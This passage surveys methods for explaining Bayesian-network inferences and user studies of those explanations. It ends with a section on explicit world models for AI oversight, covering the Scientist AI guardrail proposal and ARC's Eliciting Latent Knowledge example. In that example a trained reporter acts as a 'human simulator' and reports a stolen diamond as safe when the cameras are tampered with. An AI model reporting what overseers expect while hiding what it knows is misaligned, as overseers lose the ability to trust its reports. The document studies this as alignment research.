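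*Relevance for Robust Bayesian Network MAP-Explanations* (Renooij, 2022) suggests using relevant sets to tell users how robust a conclusion is. *Extending MAP-independence for Bayesian network explainability* (Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza, 2022) proposes MAP-independence as a possible measure of stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. But MAP-independence is a yes-or-no property. If a test could lower the probability of a disease from 95% to 51%, the diagnosis would still be MAP-independent of the test. Yet a test counts as relevant if even one result would change the diagnosis, including a result with a one-in-a-million chance. The same-decision probability handles such rare results better because it weights each result by its probability.

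### Why this answer and not another

People often ask why a system reached its conclusion instead of the one they expected. Koopman and Renooij (2021) answer this question with two kinds of explanation in *Persuasive Contrastive Explanations for Bayesian Networks*. A sufficient explanation is a minimal part of the evidence that guarantees the actual conclusion, whatever the values of the other observed variables. A counterfactual explanation is a minimal change to the evidence that would have produced the expected conclusion.

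Suppose the machine has stopped and the fuse has blown. The network infers that the pump works, but the technician expected a pump failure. The blown fuse is by itself a sufficient explanation for the network's conclusion. The counterfactual explanation is that if the fuse had been intact, the conclusion would have been a pump failure. Both explanations are short and correct, and neither needs probabilities.

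The technician could still misread the counterfactual as a prediction about repairs. It describes what the network would infer if the fuse had been found intact, not what would happen after someone replaced it. A new fuse doesn't damage the pump, and the machine would have a 90% probability of running again.

Renooij gives a larger example from Child, a network for diagnosing newborn babies, with four findings as evidence. An "oligaemic" X-ray (too little blood in the vessels of the lungs) and a "yes" for a second finding, H, were sufficient for the diagnosis. Among the four counterfactuals, a "plethoric" X-ray (too much blood in those vessels) would have led to the expected diagnosis without any other change, while a normal X-ray would have done so only if H had also been "no".

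The four findings have 60 possible combinations of values, and Koopman and Renooij's search had to compute the conclusion for 39 of them. Ten findings with five values each would have nearly ten million combinations. The master's thesis *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Bayesian Networks and their Computational Complexity* proves that, for classifiers based on Bayesian networks, finding counterfactual explanations of this kind is NP-hard and finding sufficient ones is co-NP-hard.

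### Compiling a classifier into a decision diagram

If we always use a network to answer the same yes-or-no question from the same features, we can replace it with a diagram that gives the same answers without any probabilities. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) illustrates this with a naive Bayes network for university admissions. The network computes the probability of admission from four features: work experience, a good grade average, a pass in the entrance exam, and whether this is the student's first application. The student is admitted if that probability is at least 50%.

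Work experience multiplies the odds of admission by 9.6 and good grades multiply them by 8.8. Failing the exam multiplies them by 0.71 and having applied before by 0.375. The odds start at 0.43, so a student with experience and good grades has odds of at least

0.43 × 9.6 × 8.8 × 0.71 × 0.375 ≈ 9.6,

or a probability of 91%, even with the worst values for the other two features. Experience and grades are therefore sufficient. Neither is sufficient alone, so this is a minimal sufficient set.

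The decision diagram tests one feature at a time, and can start with experience and then grades. A student with both is admitted, and a student with neither is rejected. A student with only one of them is admitted only if they have also passed the exam and are applying for the first time. The remaining tests are the same whether that one is experience or grades, so the compiler merges the two branches. The merged diagram has five tests, compared with 15 in a full tree.

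We can now list every minimal sufficient set. A student with all four advantages has three: experience and grades; experience, the exam and a first application; and grades, the exam and a first application. An explanation that gave only one of these sets would leave out the other two.

The merging removes repetition, but it also discards information. With the exam and a first application, a student with good grades but no experience has a 61% probability of admission, and one with experience but poor grades has a 56% probability. The diagram does not distinguish between them because both probabilities are above the threshold.

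In a more realistic test, Shih and colleagues compiled a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. The diagram has 630 nodes, far fewer than the 65,536 possible voting records. But one Republican's record had 30 minimal sufficient sets, the shortest of which contained nine votes, and no possible record had a sufficient set of fewer than nine. These explanations are long because they must hold for every combination of the remaining votes, including combinations that no politician would cast. Shih and colleagues mention a looser alternative called an anchor, a set of features that makes the same decision very likely but not certain.

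Compilation can also run out of space. For a naive Bayes classifier with n yes-or-no features, the known upper bound on the diagram's size grows like 2ⁿᐟ². For 100 features that is about 10¹⁵, though the actual diagram may be much smaller. Shih and colleagues prove that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard. But we needed only four multiplications to check one sufficient set, because each feature changes the odds by a fixed factor. The diagram is therefore more useful for questions about all possible cases, such as how many applicants would be admitted, than for explaining a single decision of a naive Bayes classifier.

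### The same explanations for neural networks

Sufficient sets and counterfactuals are defined only by how the decision depends on the inputs, so the same definitions apply to a neural network. Its hidden units are unnamed, but these explanations do not refer to them.

They do make the computation harder. A program can find a minimal sufficient set by starting with all the inputs and going through them one at a time, removing each one unless its removal would allow the decision to change. A 28 × 28 pixel image takes 784 checks. If each pixel is black or white and 700 of them are free to vary, a check has to cover about 10²¹¹ images, so the program has to prove the result for huge groups of images at once. No method can do this quickly for every network unless P = NP. The units of a neural network can imitate "and", "or" and "not", so checking that the network's output is always "no" can amount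 to proving that a logical formula has no solution.

Some restricted networks are easier to explain. If every input and weight is −1 or 1, a decision diagram that reads the inputs one by one only has to track the running total for each unit in the first layer. With 100 inputs and three such units, it needs at most about 25 million nodes, however many layers follow. With ten units, the limit is about 10²¹. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz found the same pattern for Shapley values.

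With Bayesian networks, the difficulty is that evaluating even one altered set of findings can be a hard inference problem. They have an advantage when their inputs are named findings, because an applicant can understand "experience and good grades", whereas a minimal set of pixels may mean nothing to anyone. This advantage comes from the inputs, so a neural network that used the same four admissions features and made the same 16 decisions would have exactly the same sufficient sets.

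### What these methods leave out

A sufficient set doesn't show how the evidence leads to the conclusion. For the babies in the Child network, it includes the X-ray and H but none of the variables between them and the disease. A doctor who doubts the diagnosis can't tell from the set which probability table to check.

It can also hide an error in the inference procedure. In the triangle of accounts, belief propagation raised the probability that X is fraudulent from 70% to 90%. Suppose a site freezes accounts above 80%. If we compute a sufficient explanation by rerunning belief propagation, we will correctly find that X's own evidence was enough for the freeze. The investigator would have a true statement about the system's behaviour, but no sign that the system had counted the same evidence several times.

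## What people understand when shown these explanations

A doctor can find an explanation of a Bayesian network's output clear and still be unable to predict what the output would be if a test result were different. Experimenters can detect this only by asking questions with right and wrong answers. Most studies of these networks instead use an easier method, asking participants to rate how well they understood.

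### A test on two small networks

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, asked 124 people 40 multiple-choice questions about two networks. One network describes a fictitious skin condition using seven variables, including a visit to a beach, the use of a sunscreen and peeling skin. Beach visitors are more likely to use the sunscreen, and both variables affect the chance of the condition, so the beach visit, the sunscreen and the condition form a cycle if we ignore the arrowheads.

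Participants first took a tutorial on a simpler network and had to get at least half of its questions right. The researchers then assigned them at random to four groups. One group saw only a standard interface with the graph and the current probabilities. The other three groups also saw a written explanation, a visual one with coloured and animated arrows, or both.

The explanations measure the contribution of a finding or an arrow much as INSITE did for findings, by comparing the target's probability with and without it. In one version of the network, using sunscreen raises the probability of the condition by 28 percentage points. The path through the beach adds 32 points, and the direct arrow subtracts 4. When findings interact, the explanation also gives the contribution a finding would have made without the others. For the stopped machine with the blown fuse, this would restore the information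 INSITE loses when it gives the stop no importance.

The table shows the odds of a correct answer with each kind of explanation, divided by the odds with the standard interface alone.

| Subject of the question | Written | Visual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of a finding | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Two causes of the same effect | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Routes from a finding to the target | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

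These effects are large. Multiplying the odds by 13.5 would raise a person's chance of a correct answer from 40% to 90%. The combined explanation was also better than the visual one for questions about findings. Nyberg and colleagues report that it was better than the written one for questions about routes, but the p-value for that comparison in their detailed results is 0.075, above their threshold of 0.05.

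However, the explanations contained the answers to all these questions. A participant could find "greatly increases" in the text and pick the same words from the list. The standard interface did not display this information, nor did it let participants add findings to see what changed, as real software does.

Three other questions required a further step, such as working out whether the condition becomes more likely if someone has eaten an ice cream that is sold mainly at the beach. None of the explanations detectably improved participants' answers to these questions. Three questions might be too few to reveal a modest benefit, but the effects were significantly smaller than for the questions about routes. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people can find information in these explanations, but much less evidence that they learn to predict what the network will do.

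The study also suggests that even a small graphical model can be hard to understand. The median mark was 52% on a seven-variable network that fits on a screen, even though three of the four groups had explanations. Mihaljević and colleagues, by contrast, consider a Bayesian network simulatable unless it is excessively large. Most participants had little or no experience of Bayesian networks and none could look at the probability tables, so trained analysts would probably do better. But Nyberg and colleagues cite research in which even experts could not predict how evidence would travel along a long path, or which of several paths would be stronger.

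Participants also rated the interface on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 50 without explanations and between 57 and 60 with them. Although participants had not been told their marks, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with those marks. The ratings therefore give some indication of understanding, but they account for only about a sixth of the variation in marks.

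### How people rated factor arguments

Sevilla and colleagues tested their factor arguments, which describe the paths from the evidence to the target, on 25 professional contacts in computer science and engineering. The participants saw three explanations of the same results from an eight-variable network of lung diseases. The baseline stated only how the target's probability had changed, with pictures of the network before and after. The second used the incremental method of Kyrimi and colleagues, which lists the important findings for and against a change. The third used factor arguments.

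The researchers dropped four participants who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. The others each judged two scenarios, rating the explanations from 1 to 5 and then choosing the one that had helped them most.

| | Baseline | Incremental | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped me understand the change | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Times chosen as most helpful | 9 | 5 | 27 |

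Factor arguments were not significantly easier to follow than the baseline, but participants rated them clearly higher for understanding. The significance test treated all 41 choices as independent, although only 21 people made them, so it overstates the certainty, but the preference is still strong. Some participants didn't understand why the incremental method had ignored part of the evidence. For a patient with an abnormal X-ray and no shortness of breath, its summary mentioned only the breathing.

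These ratings can't show whether the participants understood the network correctly. The strength given for each step of a factor argument is only heuristic. A reader who sees "strongly more likely" can't check whether "strongly" is right, and might rate an explanation with the wrong strengths just as highly.

Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, showed factor arguments to people without a technical background as well. They gave 124 participants a short introduction to Bayesian networks and a five-question quiz. Of those who took the quiz, 65% could pick out an example of a node, and 85% knew that an X-ray result can change the probabilities of its causes, against the direction of the arrows. Half answered every question correctly. But the quiz came before any explanation of a prediction, so it tested what participants understood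 from the introduction, not whether they understood the factor arguments.

Each participant then saw one of two car accident cases. In one, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage from 13% to 55%. Participants first saw the prediction alone and mostly found it clear, though they wanted an explanation. After reading two factor arguments, most agreed that the reasoning was clear and that the explanation helped them understand and increased their trust.

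Babakov and colleagues conclude that explanations significantly improved understanding and trust, but their study design doesn't support so strong a claim. Participants rated different statements before and after the explanation, so their scores can't show a change, and no group looked at the prediction a second time without an explanation. The researchers also removed 25 people who got fewer than four quiz answers right and 11 others who answered too quickly or carelessly or used AI. The ratings come from the remaining 88, who knew the basics better than the average recruit.

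The written comments are more informative. Many participants wanted to know how much each fact had contributed, especially when facts pointed in opposite directions. Others noticed a mismatch between the words and the pictures. In one argument about the accident above, the evidence "weakly" raised the likelihood of severe damage, but the picture showed the jump from 13% to 55%, which is "strong" on the method's own scale. The explanation didn't make clear that "weakly" referred to a single path, while the picture showed the effect of all the evidence together.

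### Feeling sure and choosing an explanation

People can also feel that they understand a network without any explanation. In *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience*, Raphaela Butz and colleagues (2022) asked participants to play a detective in a murder case in which Mark is dead with stab wounds and Jane has testified that she had a knife. Participants received notes on the case in five formats. Four came from published explanation methods: one that presents scenarios, one that extracts arguments, one called the incremental method, and one that gives arguments for the most probable explanation. The fifth was the plain Bayesian network, presented as if it were another explanation method.

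The researchers wanted to study medical decisions, but doctors were hard to recruit during the pandemic. They asked participants whether they could reach a conclusion, how confused they felt and what insights they had gained. Nyberg and colleagues describe this as a measure of comprehension, but Butz (2024), in *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks*, explains that the study measured only whether people said they understood.

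In a later paper by the same group, the detectives felt able to understand the plain network and found short added sentences useful. In Nyberg and colleagues' test, people with only the standard interface did far worse than the others on questions about findings and paths. The two studies used different networks and displays, so they don't prove that the detectives were overconfident. But people's feeling that they understand a plain network is weak evidence that the network is enough on its own.

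Other experiments examined which explanations people prefer rather than what they understand. *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (2013) compared people's judgements with four methods that choose an explanation from a Bayesian network. According to the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), 188 participants wrote their own explanations of an observed event, and 245 rated explanations that the researchers supplied. The "most relevant explanation" method, which may leave variables out, matched people's judgements better than the "most probable explanation" method. So did the causal explanation tree, which adds variables one at a time according to their causal influence on the event.

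People also like explanations they can act on. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks*, gave participants pairs of statements about what would have prevented a bad outcome. For heartburn, one statement could be "you had less stomach acid", which is a direct cause, and the other "you ate a banana", which is easier to act on but works through a longer chain. In 402 of 637 answers, the 49 participants with valid questionnaires preferred the option that was easier to act on. The share was 70% for heartburn, 64% for a car accident and 57% for a loan, but the loan result was not statistically significant.

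This is a problem for the incremental method, which can skip the cause that the user can change. The result's meaning for understanding is less clear, because participants never saw the networks. They may also have had reasons other than ease of action for their choices, since for the loan they chose the statement with the better chance of success 87% of the time.

All these studies use explanations designed by researchers or their programs. Tesic and Hahn (2020), in *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, instead asked experts to explain what a network had inferred. They conclude that the experts' explanations reveal limitations in existing algorithms and give future ones a concrete target. Their case study can suggest what programs should imitate, but readers might understand an explanation generated from a template better than an expert's.

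### Linear models and neural networks

Experiments on linear models have tested whether people notice when the model is wrong, which the studies of Bayesian networks did not test. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions.

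People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output for a new apartment. This supports the usual view that a short, visible formula is easy to simulate. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely, and seeing the coefficients made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that information overload was the cause.

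If a few coefficients can distract people from an obviously wrong price, a page of text about arrows and paths might distract them from a wrong probability. Babakov and colleagues treat increased trust as a success, but trust is useful only if it falls when the network is wrong, and they showed participants no such case.

One way to test how well people understand a deep network is to ask them to predict the activity of an internal unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants images that strongly activated a unit in an image-recognition network, then asked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images designed to explain the unit and 92% after seeing ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for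 guessing. The synthetic images were therefore less helpful than the photographs, which ratings alone might not have revealed. Because the test covered one unit at a time, it doesn't show that anyone could predict the network's output.

Studies with clinicians have relied more on ratings. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* separates understanding an explanation from understanding how the model makes its predictions. Participants rated attributions easiest to understand, at 0.88 on a scale where zero is neutral, compared with 0.67 for counterfactuals and 0.66 for rules. These scores are for understanding the explanation, and an attribution that is easy to understand can still mislead, as the weight of −1 on the second brain sensor did.

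Decisions may sometimes improve without any increase in rated understanding. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) compared an AI aid with the Centor score, a simple checklist that doctors already use. Participants rated their understanding of the checklist at 5.20. They rated their understanding of the AI aid at 4.97 when it showed each feature's contribution, 4.82 when it showed similar cases and 4.68 when it showed its past performance. Only the last two ratings were significantly lower than the checklist's.

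### What can be compared

These scores cannot be used to rank the three kinds of model, because the participants did different tasks and had different training. Participants who predicted apartment prices had to combine two or eight numbers, those who answered a question about sunscreen could look for the answer in a text, and those who judged a unit in an image network compared pictures. The researchers chose different tasks partly because the models have different parts to explain.

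For a fair comparison, researchers could train a linear model, a Bayesian network and a neural network to predict the same outcome from the same features, with similar accuracy. They could then ask people to predict each model's output after one feature changes, including in some cases where the model is wrong. A thesis by Orlowska has part of this design. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia compared a Bayesian network with Shapley values and with a tree-based explanation method, but the study assessed their perceptions and preferences, so it can't show which of the three they understood best.

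Even that comparison would leave Chen and colleagues' claim largely untested, because their examples are much larger. None of the experiments above tested explanations of a large graph with cycles. Nyberg and colleagues say their method scales poorly because it describes every arrow on a path. Chen and colleagues' main experiments did not measure what an investigator learns from an explaining tree.

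A small experiment could still separate the effect of cycles from the effect of graph size. One group would see the triangle of accounts, where belief propagation gives 90% instead of the correct 70%. Another would see a chain of three accounts with the same tables, where belief propagation gives the correct probability. Both groups would get a GraphExp tree and decide whether the reported probability was justified. If people accepted the 90% as readily as the correct probability, the tree would have failed to reveal the error even on a graph of three variables.

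## Explicit world models and the oversight of AI

Some AI safety researchers hope to make advanced AI easier to oversee by putting its knowledge into an explicit model of the world, such as a graphical model, instead of the weights of a neural network. To oversee a system, people must be able to check its conclusions and the reasons for them well enough to catch mistakes before they do harm.

An explicit model lets people correct one fact at a time. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner that gives a positive result for only 5% of patients without a tumour, down from 10%. An engineer changes that number in the CT scan network and leaves the tables for cancer and tumours as they were. The probability of a tumour after a positive scan then rises from 45% to 62%, and the probability of cancer from 32% to 38%. In a neural network trained on patient records, the old error rate would probably be spread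 over many weights, so an engineer would have to retrain the network and then test whether anything else had changed.

People who use a graphical model also know which algorithm they are running on it. The Alignment Forum essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues against the view that graphical models are more readable, but one commenter reasonably replies that it would be a huge advance in interpretability to find that a neural network was performing a known inference algorithm on a large Bayesian network. Anyone who uses a Bayesian network directly already knows this about their system.

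### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", a system with an explicit world model. They fear that AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, could escape human control. A Scientist AI would have no goals and would only explain observations and estimate probabilities. It could serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

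The world model generates theories. Each theory is a causal graph whose nodes are statements in ordinary or formal language, and each statement has only a few direct causes. Short theories that fit the data get the most weight. In symbols, a theory T that takes L bits to write down has the weight

P(T | data) ∝ 2^(−L) × P(data | T)

A separate inference machine estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories:

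P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | data) P(Y | X, T)

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one is three bits longer. The shorter theory gets a weight of 8/9 and the longer one 1/9. If an action is harmless under the shorter theory but has a 90% chance of causing harm under the longer one, the estimated probability of harm is 10%. A system that kept only the shorter theory would estimate that probability as zero.

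The graphs would also separate the truth of a statement from the fact that someone wrote it. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of being safe, and its maker calls it safe 99% of the time if it is and 60% of the time if it isn't. A model trained to predict text would give a probability of about 80% that the maker calls the product safe. A causal graph in which the product's safety is a hidden cause of the claim would give a 62% probability that the product is safe, given that the maker says so.

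Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable because the weighting favours compact ones made of many simple mechanisms, like theories in human science. But a short description can be hard to read, as a compressed file is. They also allow that a theory could contain the parameters of a trained predictor, as a last resort where nothing more compact fits the data. When they wrote, researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only in specialised fields, with theories short enough for neural networks much smaller than the leading ones to handle.

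### When a neural network does the inference

A readable world model can still produce answers that nobody can follow. Bengio and colleagues use Go to show that inference can be much larger than the model. The game's nine rules fit on one page of code, but strong play takes a large neural network. Exact inference on a large graph takes too much computation, so their inference machine would also be a neural network.

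This approach is called amortised inference. For the scan network, a program could use the tables to generate a million imaginary patients, choosing for each one whether they have cancer, then whether they have a tumour, then the scan result. It could then train a neural network to predict tumours from scans alone, with a penalty of −log q when the neural network assigns probability q to the true answer. About 168,000 of the patients have a positive scan and 76,000 of those have a tumour, so the average penalty is lowest when the neural network outputs 45% for a positive scan. After training, each answer takes one forward pass.

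The tables are as readable as before, but layers of unnamed units now produce the 45%. Bengio and colleagues accept that such answers "will generally remain uninterpretable", and compare them to a physicist's quick intuitions about flowing water. They want users to be able to question any part of an explanation and get more detail. The system would also generate explanations before answering and use them to improve its estimate. These explanations would affect the answer, but a forward pass would still compute the probability from them.

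The explicit model does give overseers a standard for checking the network without looking inside it. Suppose the network gave a 60% probability of a tumour after a positive scan. A positive scan has a probability of 16.8%, so the network's answer implies a 10.1% probability of both a tumour and a positive scan. The model's tables give 0.08 × 0.95 = 7.6% for the same probability, so the network must be wrong.

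Rare cases are harder to check. A combination of findings with a one-in-a-million chance will appear about once among the million imaginary patients, so the network will mostly have to extrapolate. Bengio and colleagues suggest generating extra examples of rare and dangerous situations and putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities. They also argue that more computing power would bring the answers closer to the correct ones, because the training objective has a single best solution. But they acknowledge that training can miss a good theory altogether.

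### When a neural network supplies the tables

Sometimes a neural network replaces the tables. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, point out that when a graphical model has simple linear terms, people can read its parameters as associations between variables. They can't if a neural network computes the compatibilities. On a review site, for example, the compatibility of two accounts might depend on the text of all their reviews. We could run the network on one pair of accounts and print the four numbers, but another pair would have different numbers, and we could explain the difference only by interpreting the network's weights.

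Al-Shedivat and colleagues instead use a neural network to choose a small model, which then makes the prediction. In one of their tasks, the network takes a satellite image of an area and outputs the weights of a linear model, which predicts from a household's survey answers whether the household is poor. The weight on not owning a car, for example, might be large in the countryside and close to zero in a city.

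A reader can see exactly how the survey answers led to the prediction, but not why the image led to the linear model's weights. If the network could predict poverty from the image alone, it could encode that prediction in the weight of a question that every household answers the same way, and the linear model would then explain nothing. One version of the method only lets the network combine sparse models from a shared set, which should make this harder.

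Neural networks can also weaken the connection between a hidden variable and the data. *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (Dieng, 2020) uses them to supply the conditional probabilities in models with hidden variables, aiming to combine the flexibility of deep learning with the readability of graphical models. A common problem is latent variable collapse, in which the hidden variables no longer summarise the data well. In the extreme case, P(x | z) is the same for every value of the hidden variable z, so the arrow from z to x represents no dependence. Dieng reports that changes to the models and the training make the hidden variables more interpretable.

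### What the names mean

The names of a model's variables can mislead people even when its tables are ordinary. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for "wishful mnemonics". According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful mnemonics* (2026), this means giving part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND, rather than a neutral one like G0034, without evidence that it understands anything.

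*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* applies a similar criticism to graphical models. Its example is a graph in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and slippery. If we replace the variable names with random strings, the calculations stay the same but the graph becomes much harder to understand. The essay concludes that checking whether a node labelled "tree" really represents trees is as hard as checking what a unit in a neural network represents.

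This argument is too strong for networks that people build by hand. A doctor who supplies the 95% figure for the CT scan is thinking about tumours and scans, and the scan variable gets its value from a real scanner. The argument works better for hidden variables that a program learns from data.

Suppose the hospital's records contain only cancer diagnoses and scan results, and a program learns a network with a hidden variable between them. That variable could be the tumour, with the tables we have been using. But the records fit equally well if the hidden variable is true for 27% of patients with cancer and 14.25% of the others, and the scan is positive exactly when it is true, which makes the variable a copy of the scan result. If an engineer labelled it "tumour", the system would report that every patient with a positive scan certainly had a tumour.

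Statisticians have had the same problem with factor analysis, which explains correlations between test scores by hidden factors. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's complaint that researchers name these factors and then imply that the factors exist in their own right. Everitt still thought hidden variables could be useful when they stood for concepts in a scientist's theory.

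### Models too large to read

A graphical model with knowledge as broad as a language model's might have billions of variables, too many for people to label. Reading a billion probability tables at ten seconds each would take more than 300 years. One commenter on the essay accepts that a graphical model may need fewer parts than a neural network for the same task, but argues that this helps only when the numbers are small, since five unlabelled parameters are clearly easier to understand than 5,000 but nobody could understand either a trillion or a quadrillion.

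The subject matter may be a bigger obstacle to interpretation than the type of model. To predict all kinds of human writing, any model has to represent much of what people write about. Neural networks may be relatively convenient to study, since researchers can record every value in them and repeat a run exactly, which they can't do with a brain. But some models of the same subject can still be harder to read than others. Superposition, for example, makes a neural network harder to read.

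People can also use very large explicit models without understanding all of them at once. Another comment cites the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan and an epidemic simulator called GLEAMviz. However, people wrote those programs and chose parts that made sense to them, and the commenter admits that methods for generating such programs automatically are at an early stage. Reading one part at a time is also less helpful for a densely connected graphical model.

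### Translating the machine's variables

If a machine learns its own variables, overseers have to translate them into terms they understand. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this problem using an AI that predicts what cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine whatever happened. The AI's internal state might contain information about the tampering that the pictures don't show, and ARC asks how to train the AI to report it. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a person's.

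As a test case, ARC imagines that the AI predicts by inference in one Bayesian network and that people reason with another. ARC doesn't consider this realistic, but expects that a method that fails here would probably fail in messier cases too. Suppose the AI is guarding a diamond, and its developers train a "reporter" to use the AI's internal state to answer questions about the diamond. They reward the reporter for giving the same answers as human judges.

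The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which finds the AI's variable for the diamond and reports its value, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the pictures. Both would answer every training question correctly if the judges were always right. But if a thief stole the diamond and made the cameras show a picture of it, the direct translator would report the theft and the human simulator would report that the diamond was safe. This could happen even if people could read every table in the AI's network, because they wouldn't know which variable stood for the diamond.

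ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state or are hard to predict, as a possible remedy. ARC's counterexample is a human simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person looking at the pictures would put the chance of theft at 5%, this reporter could report a theft in a random 5% of such cases. Its answers would vary but have no connection with where the diamond was.

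Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid the problem by separating "X is true" from "someone wrote X", but their system would still have to learn what X refers to. If people always judge by the pictures, "the diamond is in the room" could mean that it is there or only that it appears to be, and the training data might fit both readings. Averaging over theories would help if the system had found both readings. If they had equal weight and gave the statement probabilities of 1% and 99%, the system would report 50%, which should make the overseers suspicious.

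### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee a translation between two models' hidden variables. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable variables X₁ and X₂ but may use different hidden variables to explain them. Each agent's hidden variable must satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know it. Alice's hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observable alone is enough to determine it:

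Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

They prove that Alice's variable is a function of every hidden variable Bob could use if and only if hers is a natural latent.

To see why the conditions are sufficient, suppose we know the value of Bob's variable. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, so they can be independent only if they are constant given that value. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable. Both satisfy mediation, so each must determine Alice's variable.

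In the hospital example, the program made this choice when its hidden variable copied the scan result. The tumour is not a natural latent between cancer and the scan, because redundancy requires that knowing either one removes all uncertainty about the tumour. That uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.40 bits at first. It falls only to 0.37 bits if we know whether the patient has cancer, and to 0.20 bits if we know the scan result.

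Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. If each observable leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, and Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, then Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two batches of ten scans of the same patient, with independent errors. Each batch leaves only about 0.0003 bits of uncertainty about the tumour, so any hidden variable that fully explains why the batches agree must determine the tumour almost completely, whatever that variable is labelled. Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's own examples. Any sizeable part of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant parts are roughly independent once we know the temperature.

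The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the translation or limit how complicated it will be, and many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Averaging uncertainty can also hide the cases that matter most to overseers. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond, and in one case in 10,000 a thief takes it and fools both of them. The pictures then leave only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so its presence very nearly satisfies redundancy. But an AI whose hidden variable recorded only what the cameras appeared to show would also meet the approximate guarantee, and it would be wrong about every theft.
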